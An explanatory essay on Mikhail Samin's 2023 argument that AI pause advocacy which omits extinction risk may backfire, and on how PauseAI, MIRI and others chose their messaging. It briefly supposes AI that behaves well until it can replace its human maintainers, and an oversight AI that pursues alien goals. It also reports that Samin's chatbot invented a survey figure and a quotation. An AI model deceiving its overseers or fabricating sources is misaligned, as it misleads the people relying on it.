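# Mikhail Samin's 2023 warning that advocacy for an AI pause could backfire

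## What Samin argued in 2023

An AI pause is a halt to the development of more powerful AI, either for a fixed time or until developers can show that it is safe. Organised campaigning for a pause began in spring 2023. Many of the campaigners feared that AI could cause human extinction, but they could also win support for limits on AI by appealing to more familiar worries, such as job losses, copyright, deepfakes or energy use. That August, Mikhail Samin, who also feared extinction, warned on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI risk, that some of this campaigning might do more harm than good. He thought the danger was greatest when campaigners did not explain the risk of extinction. People on both sides of the dispute want to stop dangerous AI but disagree about how to make the case for stopping it.

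### The pause letter and the first campaigns

The campaigning followed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and published it on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The signatories, who now number 31,810, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while other AI research continued. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers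 followed them.

The letter raised a mix of concerns, including machines flooding information channels with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, the development of nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the risk of losing control of civilisation. The last two touch on existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future. But the word "extinction" does not occur in the letter, and its requests to governments ranged from tracking large pools of computing power to watermarks, liability for harm and institutions to cope with economic disruption. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff added discrimination, concentration of economic power and environmental damage to their concerns. They saw no need to choose between these problems and the larger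 ones.

Broad-coalition messaging means using concerns like these to win support for limits on AI. Extinction-first messaging means giving extinction as the main stated reason for a policy, even when other harms are mentioned. An early example is the statement on AI extinction signed by AI lab leaders and prominent academics, which LessWrong's *AI Governance* index lists under 30 May 2023.

Street protest began that same month. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold over existential risk and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group held its first protest on 23 May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In the announcement, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, and the EU in particular, for a summit on the risks of AI and a pause in development "until we are sufficiently prepared". The organisers chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI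 and was racing Google and Anthropic. By 1 June another group, the Campaign for AI Safety, had begun to post updates, which the EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page lists. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.)

### Samin and his claim

On his website, Samin describes years of political activism in Russia. He organised protests, coordinated election observers in a Moscow district, co-founded the Moscow branch of the democratic movement Vesna, and won a case against Russia in the European Court of Human Rights. He now runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, a small nonprofit that explains AI risk to policymakers and the public. He puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 70–85 percent. He thinks governments must be able to ensure that no one builds superhuman AI before people know how to do it safely.

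On 27 August 2023, Samin published *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*. "Net-negative" means doing more harm than good, which Samin measured by the chance of avoiding extinction. By that measure, a campaign that delays AI for a year and saves thousands of jobs is still net-negative if it makes extinction more likely. Earlier that summer, LessWrong users had raised similar concerns in *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* and *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*.

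Samin's claim is easily confused with one that Nora Belrose made three weeks later in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), that the pause itself would do harm. She was partly concerned about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. She wrote that researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems, and that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Meanwhile chips would keep improving, perhaps sixteenfold in ten years, so ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in ability. That would raise the risk of a fast takeoff, in which AI passes abruptly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, without the time to react that a slow takeoff gives people. She also expected research to move underground or to countries with looser rules. She thought even a worldwide pause would be a mistake, because the institutions needed to enforce it could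 lead to permanent global tyranny.

Samin wants the halt that Belrose opposes, but both judge a campaign by the law that governments would probably enact, not the one campaigners would write. They disagree about alignment. Belrose thought alignment research was going well and needed stronger models to continue, while Samin thought a solution was far off and that training much stronger models without one would be fatal.

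### Laws that address a different danger

The reason Samin calls most important concerns regulation that governments adopt for purposes other than preventing extinction. He thinks the world needs a law that prevents anyone from developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, until somebody has solved alignment. Governments rarely pass such laws. He guesses that politicians who tried to hold back a technology in the past either lost or saw their countries lose, so governments learned to manage a technology's effects and leave its development alone. To win a ban, advocates need an argument that nobody could have made about earlier civilian technologies, namely that the technology would kill everyone. Arguments about lost jobs or accidents would also have applied to the power loom or the car.

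Some advocates nevertheless propose rules without mentioning extinction. They hope to slow AI a little, build legal frameworks that could later help prevent extinction, or get to know policymakers. Samin objects that slowing AI is a "leaky proxy" for preventing extinction. People pursue a proxy because it tends to track their real goal, but a measure can slow AI and do nothing about the systems that might kill people. An advocate who counts every delay as a success will stop noticing the difference.

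He gives an example in which advocates persuade lawmakers to act against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), to stop AI from helping with biological weapons, and to require that developers can explain what their systems do. Progress seems to slow. Then OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks in GPT-6, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. The companies have addressed the lawmakers' complaints, and they keep training larger models. They rely on scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help them supervise AI that they could not check alone. The oversight system begins to pursue alien goals, and everyone soon dies.

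Samin invented the sums and products for his story, but he doesn't oppose rules of this kind. He calls such proposals "great", including those that would make companies responsible for the harm their models cause. But he argues that a company can satisfy all of them and still train a lethal system. The rules hold companies back only until they solve the problem specified in the law, and they have a strong commercial incentive to solve it.

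So far the argument shows that such laws are insufficient, which is a weaker charge than net-negative. An insufficient law might do no harm, or a little good. For it to do harm, it has to make a later and better law harder to get, and Samin locates that harm in the labour of amending a law that already exists. An advocate who had kept quiet about extinction would need policymakers to do all of the following:

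1. Listen to the advocate again, even though the bill or treaty has moved past the stage at which they took advice.
2. Accept that AI poses further dangers, on a different scale from job losses and bioterrorism.
3. Still want to help, after the surprise of learning that the advocate had worried about extinction all along.
4. Persuade everyone else whose agreement an amendment needs, including people who supported the law for its stated purpose.

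He closes his own list with "etc."

To show how bad the surprise in the third item could be, Samin asks advocates to picture the politicians they have befriended reading a *New York Times* article about Luddites who infiltrate political elites because they fear the Terminator. He considers a plan bad if such an article would ruin it. The last item worries him because lawmakers may have backed the first law on the understanding that their country would get the economic benefits of AI slightly later, once developers had fixed jailbreaks. After the developers fix them, the advocate has to tell lawmakers that the country still cannot have the benefits, for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. The issue can then easily become partisan, with the AI companies opposing the advocate.

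The list is discouraging because every item on it has to succeed. If each of the four had an independent 70 percent chance, all of them would succeed about 24 percent of the time. Samin gives no numbers, though, and the items do depend on one another, since a politician who trusts an advocate may manage the first three without much trouble. He also allows an exception for a law that contains a robust mechanism for turning it into a ban on dangerous training runs. That exception could be wide. The new AI regulator that the pause letter's signatories requested, with oversight of large computing resources, would be a better start towards a ban than a rule about jailbreaks.

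In a footnote, Samin addresses people who might be content if their work only meant that everyone died a bit later. He answers that if the same work lowers the chance of preventing the catastrophe, the loss probably far outweighs the gain, because so many future lives depend on that chance. He gives no figures, but as an illustration, two more years for 8 billion people come to 16 billion years of life. If humanity survived at its present size for only another thousand years, people would live a total of 8 trillion years, so a drop of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of survival would cancel the benefit of the delay. This calculation gives future generations full weight. Samin suggests that people who do not value future generations that highly might do better to leave AI alone and donate to charities that prolong the most life per dollar.

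### How a warning can attract governments

Samin gives less importance to the risk that governments hear about a dangerous technology and race to acquire it. He expects intelligence agencies to hear what advocates say about AI's capabilities ten times louder than what they say about its dangers. For example, an advocate might defend compute governance, which is control over the chips and data centres needed to train large models, as a way to keep bad actors from getting models that can hack everything. An official may conclude that such models are coming and that the state should build one first. Samin does not want anyone to train them, including a military trying to get ahead of the bad actors. He thinks this argument for compute governance could be acceptable if advocates made it with extreme care.

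Talk of misuse is especially prone to this, since it presents AI as a weapon that works for whoever holds it. Arguing that AI may escape control gives governments less reason to want it, since they might lose control of it too. But a government confident in its own engineers could dismiss the risk of extinction and remember only how powerful the technology is. The worry about racing therefore also applies, though less strongly, to the message Samin favours.

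### Advocates outside their field

Samin's remaining reason, which he offered as something to keep in mind, was that advocates who bring up harms other than extinction might stray outside their expertise and lose credibility by making a claim that any specialist would reject. He gave the example of a group whose web page said that bad actors would more likely than not use AI to hack literally everything, shut down the internet and cause a societal collapse. He did not name the group in the post, but later identified it as PauseAI in a comment on the EA Forum.

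Samin thought that if a politician asked a cybersecurity expert about that page, the expert would say that events would not go that way even if AI became good enough at hacking, and that the group did not know what it was talking about. The page left out defence. Developers might use the same AI to find and patch weaknesses, and Samin expected better AI to help defenders more than attackers. Owners of proprietary code can also search it for bugs before an attacker, who has to probe the system from outside. Bad actors also have little to gain from shutting down the internet. Based on his own views on AI, Samin further objected that a system able to find and exploit serious flaws much faster than people could is probably also close to being able to escape and kill everyone, so societal collapse is the wrong outcome to predict. He also worried that the page might encourage investment in offensive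 hacking. He talked to the group, and it edited the page.

Samin notes that he is not a cybersecurity expert. This is consistent with his proposed rule that people who lack a detailed grasp of a problem should say how sure they are and point to those who know more. His opening summary ties the loss of credibility to talk about harms other than extinction, but the rule applies to extinction too. Later in the post, he writes that many advocates also lack the technical background to explain extinction risk, and that people at the leading AI labs may be able to predict all their arguments and prepare replies. A campaign that focused on extinction would therefore still need people who can explain why it is a danger.

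### His advice, and what it rests on

Samin advises campaigners to explain the problem itself. He says they can simplify a great deal, but that politicians and voters are adults who can listen to an argument. He thinks this argument has an advantage over every other issue competing for politicians' time, because many experts agree that AI will kill everyone soon unless somebody does something highly unusual. In his account, regulation aimed at the problem will follow if advocates persuade everyone in the right group of people and all of them know that the others are worried too. These people can get the details from AI governance specialists, so a careful explanation of the danger may matter more than any particular bill. He also asks campaigners to be honest, to use arguments they believe, and to hold premortems, in which they imagine beforehand that a campaign has gone wrong and look for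 the causes.

Much of this argument depends on the premise that a few more years will not solve alignment. Samin states the premise in one line of his conclusion without arguing for it there. In a footnote, he adds that researchers who expect scalable oversight to work by default in less than twenty years may be losing sight of the hard parts. He had posted *Please wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* on this subject in July 2023. If he is wrong, and each additional year brings a fair chance of a solution, then a law that buys time is valuable whatever its sponsors intended.

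Samin's argument also assumes that politicians can follow the extinction argument and are willing to act on it. A comment beneath the post mentions that Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, spoke at the House of Commons in January 2023 about the possibility of AI killing everyone. That is evidence that a researcher could raise the subject in Parliament, but not much evidence that members would legislate. If they would not, a law about jailbreaks or jobs might be the best anyone could get, and comparing it with a ban on superintelligence would be irrelevant.

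Samin's argument that an insufficient law would be harmful also depends on the premise that laws are hard to repurpose. He describes the obstacles well enough but does not cite any statute that ran into them. If legislatures often widen laws after passing them, a weak early law is a starting point for a stronger one.

Under "epistemic status", the heading that LessWrong writers use to tell readers how far to trust a post, Samin wrote "idk, handwavy models, a bunch of relevant experience". He said that some people who disagreed with him changed their minds when he talked to them. He also said he had seen documents that he thought would have done harm if important people had read them, and that the writers accepted some of his objections and changed the text. Readers cannot check any of this evidence except the hacking page. Samin later added notes saying that his views had changed.

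Samin also concedes that honest arguments for slowing AI that leave extinction out "might be fine if made extremely carefully", and that when a law does aim at extinction, its help with other problems is "a nice bonus". An illustrator who campaigns against AI companies over copyright because she cares about copyright deceives nobody, and Samin would ask her only to be careful. He is more critical of people who are deeply worried about extinction but tell politicians they have come about something else.

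## The replies, and how Samin changed his mind

The people who replied to Samin's post mostly shared his fear of extinction but disagreed with him about politics. One commenter saw the post as part of an old debate about realpolitik, meaning politics guided by what is achievable rather than by principle. The commenter argued that advocates can warn about extinction and also promote policies that politicians find easier to accept, such as requiring developers to evaluate a model before releasing it. According to this commenter, many effective altruists already loudly promote such policies and mention extinction as far as they think it politically useful. They hope to slow AI down and to gain experience and contacts that will help them win stronger laws later. The commenter did not expect politicians to feel deceived, because people in public life so often say what suits their side.

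Samin did not object to promoting both, since he welcomed rules on other harms as long as advocates were open about their main reason. But "as far as politically useful" allows an advocate to decide that the useful amount is zero, which is what Samin warned against. He had also written that it "seems wrong" to propose a policy in order to look like an expert and gain influence. Politicians may forgive partisan talk from each other more easily than they forgive it from an outside specialist they consulted for a straight answer. The commenter conceded that if alignment is hard, the easier policies may not directly reduce the risk of extinction. Samin thinks it is very hard, so in his view the strategy would produce little besides the contacts.

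Another commenter thought that keeping quiet about extinction no longer worked even as political strategy. The commenter wrote that when policymakers want to understand the problem, playing down extinction makes them "less worried and more dismissive", and that many think tanks had not noticed. As evidence, the commenter cited the appearance in Parliament of Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford. Cohen appeared with Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning, on 25 January 2023 (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The Independent reported that Cohen told MPs superhuman AI "could kill everyone" and compared it to a dog that people train with treats until it finds the treat cupboard. The Oxford researchers advised MPs to regulate AI like nuclear weapons.

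The hearing took place two months before the pause letter, so some MPs had heard the claim from academics before the campaigns began. If an adviser later didn't mention it, they might reasonably take that as a sign that specialists did not believe it. But the commenter named no policymaker who had become more dismissive, and a single hearing cannot show how those MPs would have reacted to a milder message.

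Another commenter agreed that advocates could accidentally make laws against extinction harder to pass, but still preferred to start small. Politicians face elections every few years and gain little from preventing a distant catastrophe, so the commenter thought advocates should tie their proposals to something with earlier benefits. Legislators could treat simple early laws as experiments and use the results to write more complex ones, which the commenter compared to Bayesian updating, or revising a belief as evidence comes in. Deepfakes were also already inside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public consider acceptable to discuss, whereas a law aimed only at extinction would use up a lot of political capital.

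Short electoral cycles are a problem for the gradual plan too, because the minister who passed a deepfake law may have left office by the time advocates return to extend it. Legislators would also learn only a limited amount from such a law. It could show whether a regulator can get information out of AI companies, which would help in enforcing a halt. It would not show whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and if Samin is right, nobody would survive to learn from a failure of control.

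### Is a flawed law better than none?

Samin argued at length with one commenter, who supported even imperfect regulation because it would establish AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight. The commenter thought little could be done about an extremely fast takeoff, since politicians would never stop AI development altogether. But takeoff might be slow, and a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable AI incident, might change what the public and politicians believe. Governments that already had some regulation could then build on it. The commenter added that much depends on which regulations governments adopt.

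Samin replied that if survival is hard in the world people actually live in, they should try to save everyone rather than "flinch away" and hope for a slow takeoff. He thought an AI could be lethal without improving itself if it matched the smartest people at hacking and ran much faster, because it could then take over other machines and run faster still. He wrote that such a system could hack almost literally everything. This is in some tension with his earlier argument, made in criticizing PauseAI's hacking page, that better AI would help defenders more than attackers, although here the attacker is the AI itself rather than a criminal using it.

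He also doubted that a warning shot would lead governments to the right policy. It would make some regulation easier to pass, but it would also encourage governments to invest in a technology that had just proved powerful. He compared AI, as governments see it, to a gun that can kill people but also "spill out money". Governments understand why such guns should be kept away from criminals, but unless somebody explains it, they do not consider that the guns might act on their own.

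The commenter gave two reasons for expecting a slower takeoff. An AI that still needed people to maintain its hardware would have to behave well until it had robots to replace them. And a language model shaped by human writing might be less inclined to kill than a system trained from scratch to pursue a single goal. The commenter then answered the charge of flinching with a numerical example in which there is an 80 percent chance that takeoff will be slow. Strategy A, here corresponding to starting with imperfect regulation, has a 50 percent chance of working in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one. Strategy B, corresponding to campaigning for a complete halt, has a 5 percent chance in either.

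If *p* is the probability of a slow takeoff, A works with probability 0.5 × *p* and B with probability 0.05. At *p* = 0.8, A gives a 40 percent chance of survival and B gives 5 percent. They are equal at *p* = 0.1, so B is the better choice only for someone more than 90 percent sure of a fast takeoff. A person can therefore take a fast takeoff seriously and still have good reason to work on a plan that depends on a slow one.

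The sum leaves out Samin's main claim, that pursuing A may lower B's chance of working. It also treats the strategies as alternatives, but in practice some advocates would pursue A while others pursued B, or the same people would try A first. Suppose that B could still save everyone after A had failed, and that its chance did not depend on why A failed. The combined chance of survival would then be 43 percent if A did B no harm (40 percent from A, plus 5 percent of the remaining 60), and 40 percent if A ruined B completely. With the commenter's figures, the damage Samin fears would lower the chance of survival by at most three percentage points, and A would remain far better than B alone.

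The result is different if A is unlikely to work. Samin gave no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a slow takeoff is 20 percent and that imperfect laws would work in 5 percent of slow takeoffs. A then has a 1 percent chance overall. Suppose also that B, the campaign for a halt, would have a 10 percent chance without interference, and that A reduces this to 8 percent. The combined chance is about 8.9 percent, which is less than 10, so pursuing A makes extinction more likely. Samin thought that alignment would not be solved in time and that a few extra months would make no difference, which puts A's chance close to zero. For him, even slight damage to B would make A net-negative.

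The commenter, however, expected A to help B, since politicians who are used to overseeing AI may be readier to restrict it after a warning shot. Neither cited the history of another industry to show which effect is more common. Their views on messaging ended up fairly close. The commenter wrote that extinction "should be put on the table right away", so that people would respond more coherently if a warning shot came, but did not expect anyone to take drastic action on theoretical grounds alone.

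### His talks with policy people, and two edits

Samin later commented that he had talked to some policy people and "slightly updated". He now thought it might be fine for advocates to use other risks to get into the room, as long as they then talked about extinction too. This moved him partway towards the realpolitik commenter's position, but he kept the condition that mattered most to him. Politicians who hear about extinction at the first meeting will not be surprised by it later.

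He had also learned that with many policymakers it is better to start with a draft bill and the reasons for it. In the post he had suggested that explaining the danger might matter more than proposing any particular regulation. The two views are compatible if advocates use the bill to explain the danger, but the later advice makes drafting more urgent than he had implied.

Much of the comment was about harm that advocates can do regardless of their message. Samin thought it was dangerous to approach policymakers without first consulting lawyers and people with policy experience, and that someone who had talked to policymakers many times should be in the meeting. An advocate who does not coordinate with other groups can ruin an effort that would otherwise have succeeded. People in Washington told him that specific things he had worried about had already happened, with the consequences he expected.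 He did not describe the incidents, so readers cannot tell how serious they were or whether the advocates' message contributed to them.

He also warned advocates against counting meetings as progress. Policymakers who respond to an unsolicited approach may have little interest in the subject, and they are polite partly because a visitor might become important one day. Samin thought the effort they put into helping was a better measure. By that standard, a long list of meetings is weak evidence that either kind of messaging works.

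Samin added two undated notes to the top of *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*. In the first, he said he had somewhat updated his views and referred readers to a comment. In the second, he said he had changed his mind further, and that the post and the comment were still useful but "don't fully represent my current views".

Samin did not say which parts of the post he no longer believed. He does not appear to have published what he believes instead, and none of the titles of his LessWrong posts from June 2025 to June 2026 indicates that he did so there. The second note could mean that he dropped an argument, weakened it or strengthened it. People who cite the post against pause campaigns are citing a position that he no longer fully holds, but the note does not show that he now agrees with his critics.

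### Explaining extinction to the public

His later work is better documented and largely involves explaining the risk of extinction. Besides his institute, he runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund. In their fundraising appeal, *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, the two nonprofits propose to explain the danger to decision-makers, who can then press for treaties and laws, and to the public, so that AI companies face worse consequences if they interfere.

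They report that about 5 percent of people who see their long Reddit advertisements click on them, compared with a benchmark of 0.2 to 0.6 percent for the site. Each click costs as little as $0.10 and always less than $0.50. About three-quarters of the votes on the advertisements are upvotes, which is unusual for advertising on Reddit. The subject therefore attracts interest cheaply, but these figures don't measure how many people changed their minds, and the fund acknowledged in an earlier appeal that it did not know the long-term effects.

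Samin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, introduced a chatbot that answers questions and objections about extinction. ("Pilling" is internet slang for converting someone to a belief.) He designed it to imitate his own conversations with everyone from Uber drivers to MPs' staff, in which he tries to work out what the other person is missing and explain it. Users rate an answer's helpfulness from 0, "Not at all", to 10, "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, and in their appeal the nonprofits describe users as having moved nearly halfway to a complete change of mind. But the scale mixes helpfulness with persuasion, so someone who found an answer very helpful but still disagreed with it has no obvious number to choose. Samin also worried that the users who leave ratings might not be typical.

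In the LessWrong discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a commenter suggested a better test. Researchers would ask people, before and after they used the chatbot, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and would count those who added AI or moved it up the list. The commenter's own group had used this method on opinion articles and videos, and typically found that 30 to 65 percent of people added AI or moved it up. Samin called the suggestion a great idea.

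An EA Forum user called titotal had a more serious complaint. When asked about expert opinion, the chatbot had given a figure of 69 percent and a quotation, neither of which was in the paper it cited, and its links didn't work. Samin answered that the site carries a warning about false links, that the chatbot had made clear in the same conversation that most researchers do not expect extinction, and that few users ask about surveys. Still, an invented survey result is the kind of claim a specialist would reject at once, and Samin had warned in 2023 that such claims make advocates lose credibility.

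His advice to human advocates is stricter. In *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat* (2025), Samin repeats his 2023 rule that advocates should say how sure they are, and adds that they should retract any claim that turns out to be inaccurate. He argues that the other side would win a contest of misleading arguments because it has more money to spend on them.

He also gives away books. In 2025 he offered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to anyone with more than 5,000 followers on any platform. He also bought 1,500 copies in Russian and emailed 1,700 winners of academic olympiads, to whom he had earlier given Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Within days he had shipped 173 printed copies and sent 43 electronic ones. When discussing the fan fiction, Samin had said that giving printed books to random people is probably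 not cost-effective.

That year, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and outside Google DeepMind in London to demand an end to the AI race. Samin said he deeply respected their courage but wished they had not started. He thought a hunger strike could work against a target that would either give in or look like a villain, and he did not expect AI companies to give in to a few outsiders. He also thought a strike could show how seriously the strikers took the danger but would not explain why they were right, and that people who did not already agree might think them extreme. One commenter replied that the risk of extinction needs to enter the Overton window and that a strike might help. Another, who had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 percent confident that they work, was unsure whether the finding applied to hunger strikes.

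## What PauseAI, MIRI and ControlAI chose to say

While people on LessWrong argued about Samin's post, the organisations campaigning against dangerous AI had to decide what to tell the public and politicians. PauseAI runs protests and local groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once focused on technical alignment research, now prioritises policy and communication. ControlAI briefs lawmakers. All three fear extinction, but they speak to different audiences, and people within PauseAI have disagreed about where to begin.

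### PauseAI and the people it hoped to recruit

In 2025 a member of PauseAI Global, which coordinates most of the national groups, wrote on LessWrong that they had changed their mind after about a year of soul-searching. They had hoped that people who backed a pause for any reason would eventually accept the argument about extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. Talking about other harms seemed an efficient way to recruit because more people would listen.

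The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. A few media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The member wasn't sure why these efforts failed, but concluded that PauseAI should put the threat of extinction "front-and-centre" in everything it does. The member added that even successful campaigns on other harms would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction.

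The artists never joined, so PauseAI did not find out whether they would have changed their views later. One Facebook group is also weak evidence about recruitment. Artists who are angry about copyright may want payment or the removal of their work from training data, and a pause on more powerful models would give them neither. The worry about direction, however, would apply even if thousands had joined. It resembles Samin's complaint that people who pursue a proxy lose sight of the goal.

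The member gave a protest at Google DeepMind as an example of the new approach. PauseAI says it held its biggest protest up to then outside the company's London office in June 2025, accusing the company of breaking safety commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The member doubted that human survival depended on those commitments, but thought the breach was current and indisputable. The signs, speeches and a comic sketch gave extinction as a reason to care about it. The member still regarded the protest as a compromise with the news of the day.

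Another PauseAI organiser had a different experience of the public, reporting in *Explaining the Joke* (2025) that roughly a quarter to a half of the people they spoke to while handing out flyers were open to the idea of extinction risk or had already heard of it. Most of the others didn't argue but paid much more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. People were most sceptical at first if they thought the organiser favoured AI, and the strongest objections came from those who believed social change is impossible.

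These are one person's impressions from talking to people who were willing to stop. The organiser suggested that doubters put on a T-shirt, hand out flyers and record the results. But the two accounts are compatible, since someone can enjoy a conversation about deepfakes and never join a campaign against superintelligence. If even a quarter of passers-by will listen to the argument about extinction, a small volunteer movement has plenty of people to approach.

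### The official line in 2026

PauseAI's pages do not apply the "front-and-centre" rule consistently. In its answers to common questions, PauseAI says it aims to reduce the risks of AI, "including the risk of human extinction". Its *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, until people can develop it safely and under democratic control. It explains the plans for a treaty, protests and lobbying without mentioning extinction. *Core messaging and talking points* requires every spokesperson to be able to explain in plain language why AI development is dangerous and what the group wants. PauseAI has, however, made its main demand stricter by removing "temporary" from the statement its supporters sign, because some readers thought the word implied that a solution to alignment would come soon.

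Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, described PauseAI's current campaigns in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026). One of them, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses fear of unemployment to open a conversation about catastrophe and extinction. In France, it held demonstrations in three cities, signed up six partner organisations and collected more than seventy testimonies. The campaign revives part of the approach that the member of PauseAI Global had rejected, although its title already refers to something worse than losing a job. It also resembles the approach Samin came to accept after his talks with policy people.

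The British chapter is more explicit, writing in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that many people find job automation or autonomous killer robots more motivating than extinction, and that these concerns are a "good stepping stone" towards worrying about extinction. The chapter presents the risks as a single spectrum that the world moves along as AI becomes more powerful. It recognises the temptation to water down its demands, and expects the name "PauseAI" to help it resist. But the name commits the group only to a pause, and a supporter who wants a pause to protect jobs might be satisfied if the government protected jobs some other way.

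In February 2026 about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London, in a protest that PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. Da Rui and Fournes report that at the assembly afterwards, people who had come because of those harms settled on a pause "of their own accord". This is some evidence for the stepping-stone theory, but it is the organisers' account of a single afternoon, and people can agree on a pause without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

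Fournes treats the pause as a means to an end. He wrote that PauseAI's "real product" is a large number of voters who understand catastrophic and existential risk and would support any good policy against it. He thinks a movement needs one clear demand to hold it together, and that a precise demand makes it harder for politicians with other aims to take it over.

PauseAI US, a separate organisation, lets people join for any reason but raises extinction with politicians from the first meeting. It describes itself as a coalition of "all types of Americans", and it also cites surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction at one in six. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, written by a MIRI employee in a personal capacity, describes the training PauseAI US gave volunteers before they met congressional staff in Washington. The volunteers were to begin by asking for a global treaty and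 for public statements about extinction risk, and to offer a bill on evaluating AI systems as a compromise. The movement's supporters had widely differing reasons for disliking AI, and the writer thought PauseAI US was trying to channel an "avalanche of outrage" towards the treaty.

The training also promoted "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", and confrontation later divided the two organisations. In 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders. Commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote PauseAI's explanation that attacking people's character conflicts with its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI said it objected to how those leaders treated people, and did not accuse them of saying too much or too little about extinction.

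### MIRI's case for bluntness

MIRI's communications strategy, published in 2024, aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Policymakers build coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI fears that this bargaining will weaken a bill meant to keep humanity alive so much that it no longer works. It believes policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws if and only if they understand that misaligned AI smarter than people would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI asks governments and labs to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the international agreements, controls on computing power and procedures needed to halt development quickly.

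Samin worried that a law passed for some other purpose would be hard to amend, while MIRI worries that even a law with the right purpose will be weak by the time it passes. Blunt speech doesn't solve that problem, because a legislator who understands the danger still has to bargain with colleagues who don't. The plan requires persuading a great many legislators, and MIRI gives no example of a legislature that stopped bargaining because its members understood a danger.

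Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window and save its credibility. It gave three reasons for refusing:

- Many organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private while saying something weaker in public. MIRI saw a gap that it was well placed to fill.
- Audiences are numb to politics as usual and can tell when someone is manipulating them.
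- The measures MIRI wants are so drastic that only the full message will motivate anyone to take them. MIRI considered this probably the most important reason.

The gap among organisations is a reason to have one blunt group, but not for every group to be blunt. If the pragmatists all followed MIRI's example, the gap would close and nobody would be left to negotiate smaller measures.

MIRI accepts that people may discount what it says or stop inviting it in the short term, because it hopes to keep a reputation for honesty and a clear agenda. It also doesn't expect to convince a large majority of the people whom officials recognise as AI experts, and does not think it needs to. That could hurt its efforts, because a politician who hears MIRI's warning may well ask one of those experts about it. MIRI therefore aims to reach policy advisers too, especially those with a background in national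 security, and to keep arguing with technical specialists who can find its mistakes.

MIRI divided its material into "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, and "wave" content that responds to the news. A member of PauseAI Global borrowed the term "wave" for protests like the one at Google DeepMind. MIRI decided to begin with rock content and left protests to others. It also did not focus on demonstrating frightening AI abilities, partly because it believed that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most dangerous ones, it would be too late.

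One commenter on MIRI's strategy praised its candour but thought it was wrong about the danger, putting the chance of human extinction from AI this century at under 20 percent. The commenter understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80 percent without a global pause, and complained that MIRI relies on analogies and makes few predictions that can be checked before the catastrophe. Someone replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without being able to forecast the weather two months ahead. Another answered that climate forecasts for 2100 nearly always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. A group that tells lawmakers everyone will die risks its reputation on a claim that many specialists dispute. Samin saw this risk to reputation mainly in claims about other harms.

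### Soares and the evidence from a book

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the argument further in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which he wrote while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was awaiting publication. He thinks many people who understand the danger are too timid when they discuss it, particularly in Washington. He calls their communication useless at best, because it distracts from the real problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners can sense that the speaker is holding something back. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests' boldest warning was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

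Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been weaker still. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood it as a response to the risk of extinction. He pointed to remarks by Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who talked about AI regulation as a gift to China or to large technology firms. He thought a bill that relied on annual reports to stop everyone from dying would look suspicious anyway.

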